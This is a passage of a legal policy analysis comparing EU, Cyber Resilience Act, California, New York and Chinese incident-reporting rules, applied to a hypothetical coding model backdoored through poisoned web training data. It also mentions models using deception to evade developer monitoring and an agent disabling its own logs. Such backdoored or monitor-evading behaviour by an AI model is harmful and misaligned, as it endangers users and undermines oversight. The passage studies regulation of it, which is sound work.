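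The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under certain conditions, a system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

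Two other provisions, which start on the same dates, come closer to requiring a warning before any harm occurs. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, disable or withdraw it, and inform the organisations using it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also tell the authorities. When a company turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, Article 25, as amended, requires the original provider to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", which should include a confirmed backdoor.

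Alder's coding assistant is not itself high-risk, so Article 20 does not apply to it. If another company adapted it to sort emergency calls, Alder would have to warn that company under Article 25. A line in Alder's terms of use could remove this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system.

Under Article 73 (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*), a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died, and may send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A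 provider that retrained a poisoned model and deleted the old one before reporting would risk breaking that rule.

Harm to the hospital's patient would not trigger Article 73, because a general tool for writing websites is not a high-risk system. A poisoned medical device would be high-risk, but physical injuries from medical devices fall under separate device laws instead of Article 73.

Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026 under the amendments, but it will probably have little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that decide which systems are high-risk begin to apply. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model to remove a backdoor would count as such a change. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting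 template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73, but it is unclear whether a final version of the guidance has appeared.

Alder would have to report the injury under a different provision, Article 55. Since August 2025, this article has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can use to show compliance, sets more exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health. Before the attack, however, Alder would have had no serious incident to report, even though its model already had the flaw.

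### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, over a year before most of its other rules take effect (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability in a product and any severe incident that affects the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). They notify a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available, and blocking a poisoned model's trigger phrase would probably count as a mitigation.

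In the second version of the case, Alder and the maker of the hospital's tool would very likely both have to report, because somebody had exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. This would be true even if the patient had not been injured. The CRA also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, which none of the AI laws discussed here requires after an incident. If the tool's maker complied, the hospital would learn about the backdoor.

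The first version is harder to judge. Nobody has exploited the backdoor, but the definition of a severe incident includes one that is only "capable of leading" to malicious code in a user's systems. The CRA's introductory text gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. A model that is poisoned through its training data and then delivered to every customer looks similar. Alder's lawyers could answer that the attacker only edited public web pages and never touched the company's systems, and that a missing password check is insecure code rather than malicious code.

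They could also cite NVIDIA's view that poisoned data does not belong in the CVE system. But the CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not it qualifies for a CVE number. A cautious manufacturer might therefore report, while a less cautious one might not, because on ComplexDiscovery's reading fines apply only from December 2027. The site also reported that the platform would not take voluntary reports at launch, so a company that thought it had no duty to report could not use the platform to send a warning.

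The CSIRT normally passes reports to its counterparts in other EU countries, but according to the European Commission, it may delay this on cybersecurity grounds in exceptional circumstances. Competing developers are not on the list of recipients. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to tell whoever makes or maintains the component, even if nobody has exploited the vulnerability. The maker of the hospital's tool would then have to warn Alder. Alder would probably not have to warn the volunteers, because the CRA defines a component as software or hardware, and a collection of web text is neither.

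### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
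- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can happen without injury or damage, and Alder's backdoor doesn't fit it, because the model writes bad login code for customers but doesn't interfere with its developer's monitoring. So in the first version of the case, Alder doesn't have to report it to California. A backdoor that made an agent switch off its own logs might qualify, if the potential consequences were large enough.

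The injury may not change that. One injured patient is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk covers what the model itself does, whereas a human attacker carried out the break-in. The law does not define "loss of control". The first category requires only one injury, but it also requires an unauthorised modification of the weights. The attacker altered some web pages, and Alder's own authorised training run then changed the weights. A court might accept that as an indirect modification. The duty to report would be fairly clear if an intruder had broken into Alder's servers and edited the weights to create the same backdoor, and the same injury had followed.

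When a report is required, the developer must send it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the rules reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office may share the report with other parts of government, with attention to trade secrets and security, but the public cannot obtain it through a records request. Each year the office will send legislators and the governor a summary with the details anonymised and combined, the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

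SB 53 also protects some employees who warn the authorities, but mainly when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 itself. An engineer who thought Alder was keeping the backdoor secret could not be sure of that protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four categories, so the same doubts apply to Alder. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

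The "reasonable belief" wording stayed in the law, although the governor had proposed during negotiations that developers report only definite incidents, with California's 15-day deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The wording suits poisoning better than a definite-incident standard would, because a developer may never be able to prove that planted documents caused a particular failure. But the developer still has to connect the injury to its model. If the hospital's investigators blame the missing password check on a careless programmer, Alder will not learn anything that starts the reporting period.

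The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and are also exempt from public disclosure. The office will not publish a list of poisoned models. It can make rules, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* says these could also require follow-up reports and plans for sharing information.

### China's two-day rule

China requires a report much earlier. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, rules in force since September 2021 give providers of network products two days to report a vulnerability to a database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report covers the product's name, model and version, the technical details, and the possible harm and reach. The database passes the report on to other state bodies. The duty applies even without an attack or injury, so Alder would have to report in both versions of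 the case if its backdoor counts as a vulnerability in a network product. The rules define network products as hardware and software, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials would treat model weights as software.

The provider must also tell affected users if they need to act. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the provider offers a repair, unless the authorities have assessed the case. If only retraining can remove a backdoor, researchers could have to wait a long time to publish. They also may not share details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's provider, which could stop a Chinese researcher from warning Cedar about a poisoned dataset before Cedar had released anything.

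A second state database, the China National Vulnerability Database, now tracks AI flaws too. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reports that in April the database announced a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days in late March. Whether any of them involved poisoned weights is unclear. An encyclopedia article, *China National Vulnerability Database*, says that an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, runs the database. Companies must send their reports to the industry ministry's database instead, but a foreign developer may still worry about where those reports end up, since a reported trigger phrase could remain usable for months.

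### Does a flaw without harm trigger anything?

The table applies each law to Alder. "Doubtful" means that the duty depends on a reading of the law that Alder could reasonably dispute.

| Law | Who must report | No known harm | Patient injured | Deadline | Recipient | Must anyone tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | No | No, because the product is not high-risk | 15 days; 10 after a death | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | No |
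| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | No | Yes | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Doubtful | Very likely | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National CSIRT and ENISA | Only if they are affected users; component makers from December 2027 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | No | Doubtful | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | No |
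| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developer | No | Doubtful | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| China's vulnerability rules | Product provider | Yes, if weights count as software | Yes, on the same condition | 2 days | Industry ministry's database | Only affected users and makers of affected components |

Before anyone is hurt, Alder has no clear duty to report its backdoor under any law in the table, except possibly in China. The AI laws plainly cover models, but they focus on consequences such as deaths or damage. The cybersecurity laws focus on weaknesses in a product, which suits a backdoor, but their drafters had in mind programs that somebody can patch, so these laws may not cover a poisoned model.

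None of these laws requires the volunteers who maintain the dataset to report anything, or requires Alder to warn them. Birch and Cedar have no general right to a warning either. They would learn of the poisoning only if Alder told them voluntarily or if one of the narrow duties towards users and component makers covered them.

### Would a broader duty discourage voluntary sharing?

A legislature could close the gap by requiring developers to report every suspected backdoor. The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad triggers would bury serious reports and make companies warn each other less. The second effect is plausible under a rule like New York's. Suppose Birch tells Cedar about planted documents shortly after one of Cedar's customers suffered an unexplained injury. The tip might give Cedar enough reason to believe its model was responsible, and Cedar would then have 72 hours to report.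 Cedar's lawyers might prefer not to receive such tips, and Birch might hesitate to send one that could put its name in a government file.

Nobody appears to have measured whether reporting laws have had this effect on AI developers, and the little evidence available does not support the objection. The Forum's exchange began before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was still running in May. The Forum had published no poisoning cases before SB 53 either, so the law can't be the original reason it hasn't published any. But this is a weak test of a broad mandate, because SB 53 rarely requires a report.

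U.S. aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near-misses confidentially to NASA and receive some protection from penalties. Pilots have used the NASA system since the 1970s, which suggests that people will report voluntarily even where some reports are mandatory, if doing so does not expose them to punishment.

New York has tried to reduce that fear. The RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue and lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says the governor wanted to "dampen the sting of liability". Under the RAISE Act, Alder could blame whoever planted the text, but it could still be sued over the break-in, as it could under the 2015 federal Act.

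The case for mandatory reporting is that voluntary channels tell the public too little. California's legislators found that some developers' disclosures were not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. They were right that a company can keep quiet under a voluntary system. But the California and New York laws would not inform the hospital either. Officials receive a confidential report, and legislators get a yearly summary that may contain little more than a count, since there are few frontier developers and perhaps no incidents in a given year.

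Both sides therefore concentrate on what companies tell the government, but it is more urgent to tell people who can stop using the model or clean the data. A narrower duty would serve them better. A developer that confirmed a backdoor in a released model would have to warn its customers, the makers of derived products it knows about, and the maintainer of any public dataset involved. The duty would not cover early suspicions, so Birch and Cedar could keep sharing them freely. Reports would not overwhelm officials, because developers have confirmed very few backdoors outside laboratories.

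Because the duty applies only to "confirmed" cases, a company could avoid it by declining to test its model. Legislators would need to add a deadline for investigating any credible report, so that Alder could not leave the student's message unread.
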